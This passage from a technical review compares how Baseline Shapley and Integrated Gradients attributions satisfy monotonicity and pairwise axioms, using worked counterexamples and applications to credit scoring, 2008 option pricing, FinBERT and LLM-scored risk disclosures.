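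Researchers disagree about how much those points matter in practice. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that points on IG's straight line can be far from any real word, and propose a path that stays close to real words. They compared methods by hiding either the highest-ranked words or all the others, and measuring how much the prediction changed. Their method did better than IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

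*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) repeated the comparison with a different baseline, the placeholder that these models learn to read as a hidden word. With this baseline, plain IG generally did better than Sanyal and Ren's method, which suggests that the baseline had mattered more than the path. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses IG with the same kind of placeholder and notes that models that generate text one word at a time have no such trained baseline.

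The evidence on IG is mixed for models of that kind. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) starts IG's path from zero embeddings and finds that near the start, where the input is almost empty, the gradients are large and concentrate on the earliest words regardless of their meaning. In one test on a Llama model, hiding the words that IG ranked highest reduced the log-probability of the correct next word by 0.77, compared with 1.32 for a method that uses only the gradient at the actual input. The two methods were almost equal on a Qwen model. But *GrAInS* (2025) found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language models. These experiments test whether a method finds influential words, but not whether a more positive word gets a larger attribution, which is what the axioms are about.

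BShap avoids artificial words but can still produce artificial sentences. An accountant would not write "The company reported strong financial statement for this year", yet this sentence has a weight of 1/3 in the attribution of "strong".

Enguehard also proposes a version of IG that moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Before rescaling, a word's total attribution is the change in output when the placeholder replaces that word. This is occlusion, so it satisfies the restated axioms but not completeness, and it can be calculated without gradients. Enguehard then divides the totals by their Euclidean norm, which can break DIM. If a stronger adjective raises its own total from 2 to 6 and the noun's from 1 to 4, the adjective's rescaled attribution falls from 0.89 to 0.83.

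## Comparing two features or two models

Each axiom so far concerns one feature of one model, but people also have expectations about pairs of features or models. A payment 90 days late should count for more than one 30 days late, and an investor may know that one bond is more exposed to interest rates than another. BShap and IG each meet some of these expectations and violate others, depending on whether one compares total effects or effects per unit.

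### Weak and strong pairwise monotonicity

Let i be the more important of two features i and j, and let z stand for the remaining features. Chen calls f strongly monotonic in i over j if

f(xᵢ + c, xⱼ, z) ≥ f(xᵢ, xⱼ + c, z) for all xᵢ, xⱼ and z, and every c > 0.

In credit scoring, strong monotonicity means that one more long delay adds at least as much risk as one more short delay, whatever the borrower's record. Weak monotonicity requires the same inequality only where xᵢ = xⱼ. Chen's example is an applicant to a graduate programme in science or engineering. If the maths and verbal scores are equal, raising the maths score helps more than raising the verbal score. If the maths score is already high and the verbal score is very low, raising the verbal score may help more, so strong monotonicity would be too strict.

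For a differentiable model, strong monotonicity is equivalent to ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂f/∂xⱼ everywhere. Along the line from (xᵢ, xⱼ + c) to (xᵢ + c, xⱼ), feature i rises as fast as feature j falls, so the output changes at the rate ∂f/∂xᵢ − ∂f/∂xⱼ. If this rate is never negative, integrating it along the line gives strong monotonicity, f(xᵢ + c, xⱼ) ≥ f(xᵢ, xⱼ + c). Conversely, if this inequality holds, dividing the difference between its two sides by c and letting c shrink to zero gives ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂f/∂xⱼ.

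### Comparing effects per unit

A borrower may have four short delays and one long one, so total attributions would not show which kind of delay is worse. Chen therefore compares per-unit attributions. For features above their baseline values, both axioms have the conclusion

Aᵢ / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≥ Aⱼ / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

- Strong pairwise axiom: this holds whenever f is strongly monotonic in i over j.
- Weak pairwise axiom: this holds whenever f is weakly monotonic in i over j and the explicand has xᵢ = xⱼ.

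IG satisfies the strong axiom. Its per-unit attribution for any feature is the model's average slope in that feature along the line from baseline to explicand. The line is the same for both features, and at every point on it the slope in i is at least the slope in j, so the average slope in i is at least the average slope in j. The proof works for any baseline and for features below their baseline values.

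BShap does not satisfy the strong axiom. Chen's counterexample is

f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (4, 1).

Let x₁ count long delays and x₂ short ones. The slopes of f in x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 10 to 9 everywhere, so f is strongly monotonic in x₁ over x₂. The four long delays add log 41 ≈ 3.71 when added to the baseline, and log 50 − log 10 ≈ 1.61 when added after the short delay. BShap₁ is the average of the two, about 2.7. The short delay adds 2.30 on its own and 0.20 after the long ones, so BShap₂ is about 1.3. BShap therefore attributes about 0.67 to each long delay and 1.25 to the short one, which is the wrong order.

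IG divides the output, log 50 ≈ 3.91, in the ratio 10 · 4 to 9 · 1. It gives about 3.2 and 0.7, or 0.80 per long delay and 0.72 per short delay. Other explicands show what goes wrong with BShap:

| Explicand | BShap per long delay | BShap per short delay | IG per long delay | IG per short delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| (4, 4) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| (1, 4) | 1.32 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

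The first delay on a clean record has by far the largest effect. BShap's attribution for the one short delay gives that first step a weight of one half, while its attribution for the four long delays spreads the same step over all four. The feature with fewer delays therefore looks worse per delay than it is.

This failure requires both diminishing effects and an interaction in which delays of one kind reduce the effect of the other. If the model were a sum of two separate curves, strong monotonicity would require the curve for long delays to be at least as steep at its flattest point as the curve for short delays is at its steepest, and BShap would rank them correctly.

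Chen warns that customers who saw the BShap figures could conclude that long delays do less harm. They would reach this conclusion only if they divided each attribution by the number of delays of that kind, because long delays have the larger total at (4, 1), 2.7 against 1.3. The danger is greatest when a lender reports effects per late payment, or when customers use the figures to decide which kind of delay to avoid.

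### The weak axiom depends on the baseline

Both methods satisfy the weak axiom if the two features also have equal baseline values. For IG, the features then stay equal along the whole line, and weak monotonicity orders the slopes wherever the features are equal. The proof for BShap uses a formula given below.

With unequal baseline values, both methods can fail. Chen uses the model

f = 4.5x₁ − x₁² + 4x₂ − x₂², with both features between 0 and 2,

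which is weakly monotonic in x₁ over x₂. At (2, 2) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 5 and 4, in the right order. With baseline (1, 0), they are 1.5 and 4, or 1.5 and 2 per unit. The baseline has already used up the steepest part of the curve for x₁. In the admissions example, this would happen if the baseline were the average admitted student, who is already good at maths.

The same example is a counterexample to a theorem in Chen's paper that any method satisfying the strong axiom also satisfies the weak one. IG satisfies the strong axiom for every baseline but violates the weak axiom with baseline (1, 0). The theorem holds only for models that are strongly monotonic, because the weak axiom also covers models that are only weakly monotonic, to which the strong axiom does not apply.

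### The strong pairwise axiom conflicts with DIM

Chen notes that neither BShap nor IG satisfies all the monotonicity axioms and calls for modified or new methods that do. No linear method can satisfy all of them.

If a model depends only on the sum of its features, all its slopes are equal, so each feature is strongly monotonic over every other. Applying the strong axiom in both directions shows that their per-unit attributions must be equal. This property is called proportionality, and IG satisfies it but BShap does not.

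Friedman and Moulin's impossibility result therefore applies, so no method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and AIM can satisfy both DIM and the strong pairwise axiom. If a lender wants a further late payment never to reduce its own attribution, and long delays always to rank above short ones per payment, the lender must give up one of these aims or one of the basic axioms.

### Comparing total effects

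Chen and Guo need an axiom for words, which have no units, so they compare total effects. Their pairwise axiom is: if

f(xᵢ, x′ⱼ, z) ≥ f(x′ᵢ, xⱼ, z) in every context z,

then Aᵢ ≥ Aⱼ. The premise compares switching only feature i to its explicand value with switching only feature j.

BShap satisfies this axiom. Chen and Guo prove it by matching each coalition S in the formula for BShapᵢ with a coalition S′ in the formula for BShapⱼ. If S contains j, they replace j with i to get S′, and otherwise S′ = S. Let T be the members of S other than j. There are two cases:

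- If S does not contain j, both features join the same coalition T. The two contributions are v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) and v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T), and v(T) cancels when we subtract one from the other.
- If S contains j, feature i joins T ∪ {j} and feature j joins T ∪ {i}. Both end at v(T ∪ {i, j}), which cancels.

Each case leaves v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}), which the premise makes zero or positive. Adding the weights from the two cases gives an exact formula:

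BShapᵢ − BShapⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ],

where T runs over the sets that leave out both features. The weights are positive and add up to 1. With two features there is only one term, so in the logarithm example the difference between the attributions is log 41 − log 10 ≈ 1.41.

This also proves the weak axiom for BShap. If the two features have the same explicand value and the same baseline value, weak monotonicity implies the premise. Both features are then the same distance from their baselines, so comparing their total attributions is the same as comparing their per-unit attributions.

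IG violates the total-effect axiom. In the running example, switching only x₁ or only x₂ leaves the output at zero, so the axiom requires the two features to have equal attributions. BShap always gives them equal attributions, but at (3, 1) IG gives x₂ three times as much as x₁.

In one of Chen and Guo's examples, a sentence about Tesla scored by FinBERT, BShap attributes 0.78 to "stable", 0.12 to "gross margin" and 0.04 to "earnings". Chen and Guo use the pairwise axiom to explain why "gross margin" ranks above "earnings", but the attributions do not show that the axiom's premise holds. By the exact formula, the difference of 0.08 is the average of two comparisons, one with "stable" in the sentence and one without, and one of these could be negative. The four model outputs in these comparisons would show whether the premise holds.

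The premise does hold in Chen and Guo's industry example, since "AI" alone makes "technology" more probable than "lending" alone does. But they also use the axiom to explain why the attribution of "AI" is larger in magnitude than that of "lending", which is −0.22. The axiom orders only signed values, so it doesn't support a comparison of magnitudes.

### Late payments as separate players

Since IG is poorly suited to counts, Chen also wants a modified Shapley value that satisfies the strong pairwise axiom. The exact formula shows that one exists. It treats each late payment as a separate player and adds up the players' Shapley values for each kind of delay.

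The proof of the axiom compares one long delay with one short delay. By strong monotonicity with c = 1, adding the long delay to any set T of other players gives an output at least as high as adding the short one. The formula therefore gives each long delay at least as large an attribution as each short one. In the logarithm example at (4, 1), this method gives 0.79 per long delay and 0.74 per short delay. It needs no derivatives, so it also works for tree models.

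This is the Aumann–Shapley method for whole-number demands. It necessarily violates DIM, and Ann's falling charge in the earlier cost-sharing example is one such violation.

### The same feature in two models

Chen and Gao consider an investor who compares two assets that depend on some of the same features, such as the interest rate. Let f and g be the pricing models. Then f dominates g in a shared feature i if

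∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂g/∂xᵢ

whenever the shared features have the same values in both models, whatever the values of the others. The axiom of first-order monotonic dominance requires that Aᵢ for f is then at least Aᵢ for g, provided that the shared features have the same explicand and baseline values in both.

Chen and Gao derive this from three other axioms. Two are linearity and AIM, which requires a non-negative attribution for a feature that never lowers the output. The third, generalised dummy, requires that adding a feature the model ignores does not change any other feature's attribution. The derivation has three steps:

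1. Give both models the same list of features by adding to each the ones it lacks, as dummies. By generalised dummy, the attributions do not change.
2. Let h = f − g. Its slope in feature i is never negative, so by AIM its attribution for feature i is not negative.
3. By linearity, that attribution is the attribution under f minus the attribution under g.

BShap and IG satisfy all three axioms, so both satisfy dominance. For methods that are linear and satisfy dummy, dominance also implies AIM, since g can be a constant.

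Schut and colleagues' method, which moves features in groups of m, violates generalised dummy because an extra feature changes the groups. For min(x₁, x₂) at (4, 3) with a zero baseline and m = 2, the method gives x₁ an attribution of 0. If we add a third feature that the model ignores, the attribution becomes 1. The slopes are the same in both cases, so dominance requires equal attributions.

The axiom also assumes that the feature is above its baseline value. At x = −1 with a zero baseline, 2x dominates x, but its attribution is −2 while that of x is −1. Dividing both attributions by the signed distance from the baseline, −1, gives 2 and 1, which restores the right order.

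Two bonds that each pay 100, one in five years and one in ten, illustrate the use of dominance. As long as the interest rate is below about 13.9%, a small rise costs the holder of the ten-year bond more. At a rate of 5%, with a baseline of zero for both the rate and the amount, BShap attributes −11.1 to the rate for the five-year bond and −19.7 for the ten-year bond, while IG attributes −10.6 and −18.0. For someone who owns the five-year bond and has shorted the ten-year bond, the rate's attribution is therefore positive, 8.6 with BShap and 7.4 with IG. Chen and Gao point out that attributions can reveal the risk that remains after a hedge in this way.

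Chen and Guo restate dominance without derivatives. Their version assumes that moving feature i from its baseline to its explicand value adds at least as much to f as to g in every context. BShap still satisfies the axiom, but IG does not, because it also depends on how the model behaves between those two values. For f = x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ and g = 0, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 adds nothing to either model, yet at (1, 1) IG attributes −1/6 to x₁ under f and 0 under g.

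They apply this version to "stable earnings" at two companies, treating FinBERT with each company's name as a separate model. "Earnings" gets an attribution of 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola, but the attributions alone do not establish dominance. By completeness, the published scores imply that the baseline sentences score about −0.13 for Amazon and −0.22 for Coca-Cola, so part of Coca-Cola's larger total attribution comes from its lower baseline score.

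### Young's two theorems

Comparing one participant across two situations is an older idea than feature attribution. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, compares two games with the same players. If a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in the other, the player's payoff in that game should be at least as large. The Shapley value meets this condition because it is a weighted average of what the player adds to each coalition, with fixed weights. Young proves that no other method meets it together with completeness and symmetry. Linearity and dummy follow from these three conditions.

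The proof uses simple games in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a certain set R, and 0 otherwise. Every game is a sum of multiples of these, and the proof is by induction on the number of terms. With no terms, the game is zero everywhere, so by symmetry and completeness everyone gets zero. Otherwise, consider a player who is outside the set R of some term. Deleting that term does not change what this player adds to any coalition, so the payoff is the same as in the smaller game, where it is already known to be the Shapley value. The players who belong to R in every term are interchangeable, so they share the remainder equally, as they do under the Shapley value. (Young allows only games in which merging two coalitions never loses value. Model outputs need not have this property, but the induction works without it.)

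Chen and Guo's version of dominance is Young's condition applied to model outputs. The two conditions are identical if each feature can take only two values, the explicand's and the baseline's. In that case, BShap is the only method that satisfies dominance, completeness and symmetry.

The corresponding theorem for IG comes from cost accounting. *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) considers a firm that divides the cost of common facilities among its products. If the marginal cost of a product falls at every level of production, its managers should be charged less per unit, or they would have no reason to become more efficient. The Aumann–Shapley method, from which IG derives, is the only symmetric method that satisfies this principle. This result does not assume additivity either. *Monotonicity and the Aumann‐Shapley cost-sharing method in the discrete case* (2014) extends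 the approach to whole units, using monotonicity and a condition on merging and splitting participants.

The two theorems rest on similar principles but lead to different methods because their conditions compare different quantities. Young's condition for games compares what a player adds by joining a coalition, while the condition for costs compares slopes of the cost function at every level of production.

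### Different features in different models

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's symmetric monotonicity axiom combines both kinds of comparison. If the slope of model F in feature i is at most the slope of model G in feature j at every point between baseline and explicand, then the per-unit attribution of i under F is at most that of j under G. A feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution. The strong pairwise axiom is the special case in which F and G are the same model.

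They prove that IG is the only method for analytic models that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, completeness, linearity and dummy. The product x₁²·x₂ with a zero baseline shows how these axioms determine the attributions:

1. The slope of x₁·x₂² in x₁ is x₂², and so is the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂. Their per-unit attributions must be equal. By dummy and completeness, x₂ gets all of x₂³/3, or x₂²/3 per unit. So x₁ gets x₁·x₂²/3 under x₁·x₂², and by completeness x₂ gets the other two-thirds.
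2. The slope of x₁²·x₂ in x₁ is 2x₁·x₂, and so is the slope of x₁·x₂² in x₂. The per-unit attribution of x₂ under x₁·x₂² is (2/3)·x₁·x₂, so x₁ gets (2/3)·x₁²·x₂ under x₁²·x₂.

This is how IG divides the credit, in proportion to the exponents. The general proof covers all such products by induction, extends the result to polynomials by linearity, and then bounds any other model's slope between the slopes of two polynomials. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add an axiom similar to AIM or compare the models over small steps instead of using derivatives.

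BShap must violate symmetric monotonicity, and step 1 contains a counterexample. At (1, 1), BShap attributes 1/2 to x₁ under x₁·x₂² and 1/3 to x₂ under x₂³/3. The slope of the first function in x₁ and the slope of the second in x₂ both equal x₂² at every point, but BShap averages them over different points. While x₁ moves, x₂ is fixed at either 0 or 1, so the average of x₂² is 1/2. When x₂ moves, it passes through every value from 0 to 1, so the average is 1/3.

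Equal distances help when comparing two features within a single model because the outputs with both features switched and with neither switched are the same for both features, so they cancel. These outputs do not cancel when comparing two models, so equal distances do not help in that case.

Chen and Guo reach the same negative conclusion for words, but their version of the axiom is too strong for almost any method. Its premise compares what feature i adds to f with what feature j adds to g only when the other of the two features is at its baseline value. Take f = x₁ and g = 4x₁·x₂, with a zero baseline and explicand (1, 1). Alone, x₁ adds 1 to f and x₂ adds nothing to g, so the axiom requires x₁'s attribution under f to be at least x₂'s attribution under g. But dummy and completeness make the first attribution 1, and symmetry and completeness make the second 2, so every method that satisfies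 these three axioms, including IG, violates Chen and Guo's axiom.

### Choosing between BShap and IG

Chen recommends BShap when only individual monotonicity matters, and IG when strong pairwise monotonicity is involved. A credit model usually has both properties, so it is more useful to choose based on what people will compare. If they compare late payments across applicants, DIM matters and BShap is the better choice. If they compare the effect of one long delay with that of one short delay, IG is better, but for a tree-based model the better choice is the method with a player for each payment. Either method works for comparing how strongly two models respond to the same feature.

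Changing the features can sometimes avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues consider a lender who records the total number of late payments and the number of long ones, instead of separate counts of short and long ones. Raising the number of long late payments while the total stays fixed turns a short one into a long one. Strong pairwise monotonicity then becomes ordinary monotonicity in the number of long late payments, which BShap handles correctly.

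But this changes the meaning of the attributions, and under BShap it also changes their sum. Chen and colleagues use the model σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), where x₁ counts short delays and x₂ long ones. At (0, 40, 20) with a zero baseline, BShap attributes about 1/2 to the two delay features together. If the features are instead the total number of delays and the number of long delays, it attributes about 2/3 to them together. IG attributes about 0.8 to the two delay features in both cases.

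The new features also make BShap evaluate impossible inputs, such as 40 long delays when the total is zero. IG avoids this because both counts grow in proportion along its straight-line path.

Unrealistic combinations can also arise without recoding. Chen and Gao compare the US stock market on 1 August 2008, when the S&P 500 index was about 1270 and volatility was 0.23, with 21 November, when the index was 756 and volatility was 0.81. To explain the change in an option's price, BShap evaluates the model at a high index with high volatility and at a low index with low volatility. The 2008 data contain neither combination, since volatility tends to rise when share prices fall. IG's straight line passes near some of the observed data, so Chen and Gao prefer it for periods of crisis, even though it does not satisfy DIM.

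## What the axioms show about a trained model

Each axiom requires a certain pattern in the attributions whenever the model has a certain property. People who explain a trained network usually want to reason in the opposite direction, from the attributions to the model. If a method satisfies an axiom and its attributions break the pattern, the model lacks the property. Attributions that fit the pattern don't establish that the model has the property, because models without it can produce the same pattern.

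If the attribution method violates the axiom, even attributions that break the expected pattern don't show whether the model has the property. The table shows what can be concluded from five observations when the features are above their baseline values.

| Observation | With BShap | With IG |
|---|---|---|
| A feature's attribution is negative | The model is not monotonic in it | The same |
| Raising a feature lowers its attribution | The model is not monotonic in it | The model does not have IME in it |
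| Raising a feature raises its per-unit attribution | The model is not concave in it | The same |
| Raising a feature lowers its per-unit attribution | The model is not convex in it | The same |
| Long delays get less per unit than short ones | Nothing | The model is not strongly monotonic in long delays over short ones |

A falling per-unit attribution therefore rules out IME (unlike DME, IME requires convexity), but it does not establish DME. These inferences also do not show where the violation is. It can be at any input the method uses, possibly far from the explicand.

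### A late payment that lowered the risk

The 2023 paper by Chen tests these inferences on the Kaggle credit data, with nine features and a zero baseline. One model is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The other is a monotone additive model, which combines a joint function of the three late-payment counts with a separate curve for each of the other six features. Its training enforced strong pairwise monotonicity on the three counts. Both models rank a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter about 80% of the time (their AUC), so the constraints reduced accuracy little or not at all.

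Chen explains the ordinary network's prediction for an applicant with three payments at least 90 days late, one 60–89 days late and one 30–59 days late. Adding a second payment 30–59 days late lowered the predicted probability of default by 0.015. These two model calls are enough to show that the network is not monotonic in that feature.

The attributions would not have revealed this. BShap's attribution for the feature rose, as it would in a monotonic model. IG's attribution fell, but this can also happen in a monotonic model because IG violates DIM. The fall does prove that the network lacks IME in the feature. Both methods gave the feature a positive attribution before and after the change, which Chen takes as a sign that the model performs well on average. Positive attributions don't show whether the model is monotonic, because AIM only implies that a negative attribution proves a violation.

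The attribution could rise because BShap takes a weighted average over contexts. Eight of the applicant's features differ from the baseline, so the context in which all the other features have their explicand values has a weight of 1/8. The fall of 0.015 in that context lowers the attribution by only about 0.002, and it was outweighed by increases in other contexts, including those of people with the same late payments but no income. By completeness, the attributions of the other features must have fallen by more than 0.015 in total, although their values had not changed.

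IG revealed a different fault. Its attribution per payment was lower for payments at least 90 days late than for those 60–89 days late. Since IG satisfies the strong pairwise axiom, the network cannot be strongly monotonic in the longer delays over the shorter ones. BShap showed a similar pattern, but this doesn't prove a violation because BShap doesn't satisfy the axiom. Chen concludes that the network should not be used for this prediction. However, the violation might occur only at fractional counts, such as one and a half late payments, which IG's line passes through. Establishing a violation for real applicants would require comparing outputs at whole numbers or treating each payment as a separate player.

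### A false alarm at (2, 1, 0)

For the monotone additive model, Chen calculated attributions for every combination of zero, one or two late payments of each kind. At (2, 1, 0), with two payments at least 90 days late and one 60–89 days late, BShap attributes less to each of the longer delays than to the shorter one. IG orders them correctly, as does the model itself, so the BShap result wrongly suggests a fault in the model.

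The two-feature formula shows when this happens. Let g(a, b) be the increase in the model's score from a longer delays and b shorter ones. BShap reverses the order at (2, 1, 0) exactly when

g(2, 0) − g(0, 1) < g(2, 1) / 3.

The two longer delays can add more to the score than the shorter one and still get a smaller attribution per payment if the gap is less than a third of the total. The gap is small if effects diminish quickly. Chen expects more of these reversals at higher counts.

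### Option prices in 2008

Chen and Gao trained two networks on 123,969 records of US index options from 2008, one for calls and one for puts. The features were the share price (here the level of the index), the interest rate, the time to expiry, the strike price (the option's fixed price) and the volatility. The root-mean-square prediction error was 3.73 for calls and 3.85 for puts.

In the main example, Chen and Gao varied the share price from 1,300 to 1,500 and kept the other features fixed. Both methods produced the IME pattern for a call and the RDME pattern for a put, as financial theory predicts. Chen and Gao say these results validated their theorems, but the theorems are about models that have IME or RDME, and nobody had checked whether the networks do.

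The networks' accuracy does not settle this either. With the example's strike price of 1,150, 0.2 years to expiry and volatility of 0.27, the call's Black–Scholes price rises by about 92 as the share price goes from 1,300 to 1,400, and by about 98 from 1,400 to 1,500. A straight line can stay within 2 of this curve, less than the network's typical error. A network could therefore miss the curvature in this range and still be about as accurate.

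IG violated DIM for another put, while BShap did not. The baseline had a share price of 1,250, a strike price of 1,240 and a volatility of 0.25. The explicand had a strike price of 1,300 and a volatility of 0.4, and Chen and Gao varied its share price from 1,220 to 1,320. A put loses value as the share price rises, so DIM requires that the share price's attribution never rise with it. Chen and Gao blame the violation on the option's Gamma, the rate at which the slope changes, which is large when the share price is close to the strike price.

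The Black–Scholes formula does not support this explanation. At a share price of 1,300, the average slope along IG's path is about −0.43. In the formula for the IG attribution's rate of change, Gamma adds only about 0.04, so the attribution should fall by about 0.39 for each one-point rise in the share price. Over the whole range, it should fall steadily from about +15 to −29. The violation therefore comes from the network's departure from Black–Scholes. Either the network's output rises with the share price somewhere, or its slope changes much more sharply than the Black–Scholes slope.

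### Kinks and jumps

Chen and Gao's networks consist of ReLU units, so one can't use second derivatives to check whether they are concave or convex in a feature.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this check is easy. Write the network as

f(x) = c + Σ aₖ · max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ),

where the sum runs over the hidden units. As feature i rises past the kink of unit k, the slope in that feature changes by aₖ·|wₖᵢ|, where wₖᵢ is the unit's weight on the feature. If aₖ is zero or negative for every unit that uses feature i, the network is concave in that feature in every context. If all of these aₖ are zero or positive, it is convex. With mixed signs it usually has neither property, unless kinks cancel or lie outside the permitted range. If a sigmoid then turns the output into a probability, the test applies to the log-odds.

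Deeper networks, such as Chen and Gao's with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, have no equally simple test. One can calculate outputs at equally spaced values of the feature in many contexts and look for a step larger than the one before. Such a step disproves concavity, but the network may still not be concave in the feature if the search finds none.

A network can also lack a property that the true relationship has. Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated points from an additive function, for which BShap and IG agree exactly. The two methods gave different attributions on the trained networks, so the networks had learned interactions that the function lacks. The differences were not large, but even a small error can violate a property that must hold in every context.

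Jumps are a bigger problem for IG than kinks. *RiskTrace* (Sui and Tang, 2026) examines eleven sets of rules for calculating capital, margin and similar financial charges. Integrating along a straight line from an empty portfolio gives attributions with the correct total under ten of them, though four of those ten require restricted inputs. The Shapley value gives the correct total under all eleven, though three require restricted inputs.

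One of their examples is a charge on two trades of sizes x₁ and x₂, equal to x₁ + x₂ if x₁ is smaller than x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ otherwise. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG's path follows the line x₁ = x₂, where the charge jumps, so IG does not exist. BShap gives the trades attributions of 2 and 1. If x₂ rises to 1.01, the total charge falls from 3 to 2.01 and BShap₂ falls from 1 to 0.51. By DIM, the fall in BShap₂ alone proves that the charge is not monotonic in x₂.

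### Inputs the model has never seen

In the earlier example of the 2008 crash, BShap uses the network's option prices for combinations absent from the data, such as a pre-crash index level with crash volatility. These prices are extrapolations. If they cause BShap's attributions to violate a pattern, the network still lacks the corresponding property, but perhaps only for inputs that never occur.

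Chen and Gao's convex geometry axiom addresses this problem. It applies when the region covered by the training data is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the explicand and the baseline are in this region, calculating the attributions must not require model outputs from outside it. IG satisfies the axiom because it stays on the line between the explicand and the baseline, but BShap violates it.

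IG's advantage has two limits. The training data need not fill a convex region, so the line may still pass through regions without data. IG also uses partial derivatives, which describe how the output changes when one feature moves alone. If features always moved together in training, the data do not determine these derivatives, even at points on the line.

For example, suppose two features add up to 1 in all the training data. The models x₁ and 6x₁ + 5x₂ − 5 then give the same output for every training example. With baseline (0, 1) and explicand (1, 0), the whole line between them lies within the data, but IG's attributions are 1 and 0 for the first model and 6 and −5 for the second. Both models are monotonic in both features, so knowing the direction of the effects would not help choose between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can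 be faithful, complete and stable across models at the same time, and formalises the result in the proof checker Lean.

### The baseline decides what is tested

Sarpong and Commey stress that the way a method represents absent features affects its attributions. For BShap, the baseline also determines the contexts in which a violation can appear. Chen's zero baseline describes someone with no income, debts or loans, so many of the contexts behind the applicant's attributions are unrealistic.

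Both methods would have revealed the fault in the network with a different baseline. If the baseline is the applicant's original record and the explicand is the record with the additional late payment, only one feature differs, so BShap and IG both attribute the whole change of −0.015 to it. The feature is above its baseline value but its attribution is negative, so by AIM the network is not monotonic. Chen recommends this historical baseline but does not use it in the experiment.

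If the method satisfies the axiom for every baseline tried, a violation with any one of them proves that the model lacks the property. Trying many baselines therefore cannot produce a false alarm, whereas repeating a statistical test eventually produces a false positive by chance.

### Scoring company risk disclosures

Chen and Guo apply BShap to the scores, from 0 to 10, that ChatGPT 5.2 gave the risk sections of US companies' annual reports. Each risk heading was a feature, and the baseline was an empty text. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it failed, scored 10.0. On average over 30 runs, BShap attributed 4.04 of this to credit risks, 2.75 to market and liquidity risks, 1.02 to operational risks, 1.01 to legal risks, 0.96 to strategic risks and 0.22 to general risks.

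Chen and Guo find this breakdown reasonable, because rising interest rates and a lack of liquidity contributed to the bank's failure. But Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10.0, so the total does not distinguish the two banks. This is partly because the prompt required ChatGPT to use the full scale and to give the empty text 0. ChatGPT also received the whole report before scoring every combination of headings in one reply, so it did not score each shortened text separately. Its training data almost certainly covered Silicon Valley Bank's collapse.

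Chen and Guo write that each heading's attribution should always be non-negative, "as guaranteed by the average individual monotonicity axiom". The axiom guarantees this only if adding a heading never lowers the score, whatever other headings are present. A section about insurance or hedging could lower the score by making other risks seem smaller. Chen and Guo do not report testing whether adding a heading ever lowers the score, although the scores they collected would allow it. Six headings have 64 combinations, which give 32 comparisons for each heading.

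The guarantee also depends on the baseline. When Chen and Guo compared the shoe company Crocs' 2021 report with its 2020 report, economic risks got an attribution of −0.70. The negative value makes sense because the pandemic had become less threatening. It does not contradict AIM, whose premise does not hold when a newer text describes a smaller risk.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly, for example whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. The paper proves that for rich classes of models, no test based on complete and linear attributions, which include BShap and IG, is guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

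A model with one feature shows the main idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the explicand 1. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0). Whatever the model does near 1, we can choose its value at 0 to produce any attribution. The attribution can therefore be 1 whether the model rises or falls near 1. For several features, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on only one of them. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models to contain the necessary functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

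The theorem states that a test's specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. For a test that has to detect models that fall near the explicand, specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the test passes the model, and sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it flags the model.

A broken axiom still shows that a model is non-monotonic. Suppose a test flags a model as non-monotonic only if a feature above its baseline has a negative BShap attribution. The test never flags a monotonic model, so its specificity is 1. It misses some non-monotonic models, including Chen's network, so its worst-case sensitivity is 0. By this measure, the test is no better than a coin toss, even though every model it flags is non-monotonic.

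Bilodeau and colleagues consider averages over models as well as the worst case. They take the models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. They conclude that the signs differ at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between 1/2 and 1. This condition is not sufficient, because for n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The result does hold if the baseline values also average zero. For n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ about 31% of the time.

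The experiments cover five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The ground truth came from moving one feature by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. In almost all tests, SHAP and IG were close to random guessing on whether a feature mattered and on the direction of its effect. Simple gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. IG's results also varied with the baseline, and there was no way to know in advance which one would work.

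### Does restricting the models answer the objection?

The monotonicity and marginal-effect axioms apply only to models with a known shape, and this class is not rich enough for the theorem. If we know that a model's output never falls as a feature rises, the construction cannot use a model whose output falls. But then we already know the direction of the effect, so we do not need attributions to find it.

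Monotonicity alone does not ensure that an attribution shows how much the output would change if the feature changed further. For example, at x = 1 with a zero baseline, x has an attribution of 1 in both min(2x, 1) and max(0, 2x − 1). The first model is flat from x = 1/2 onwards, while the second is rising with a slope of 2.

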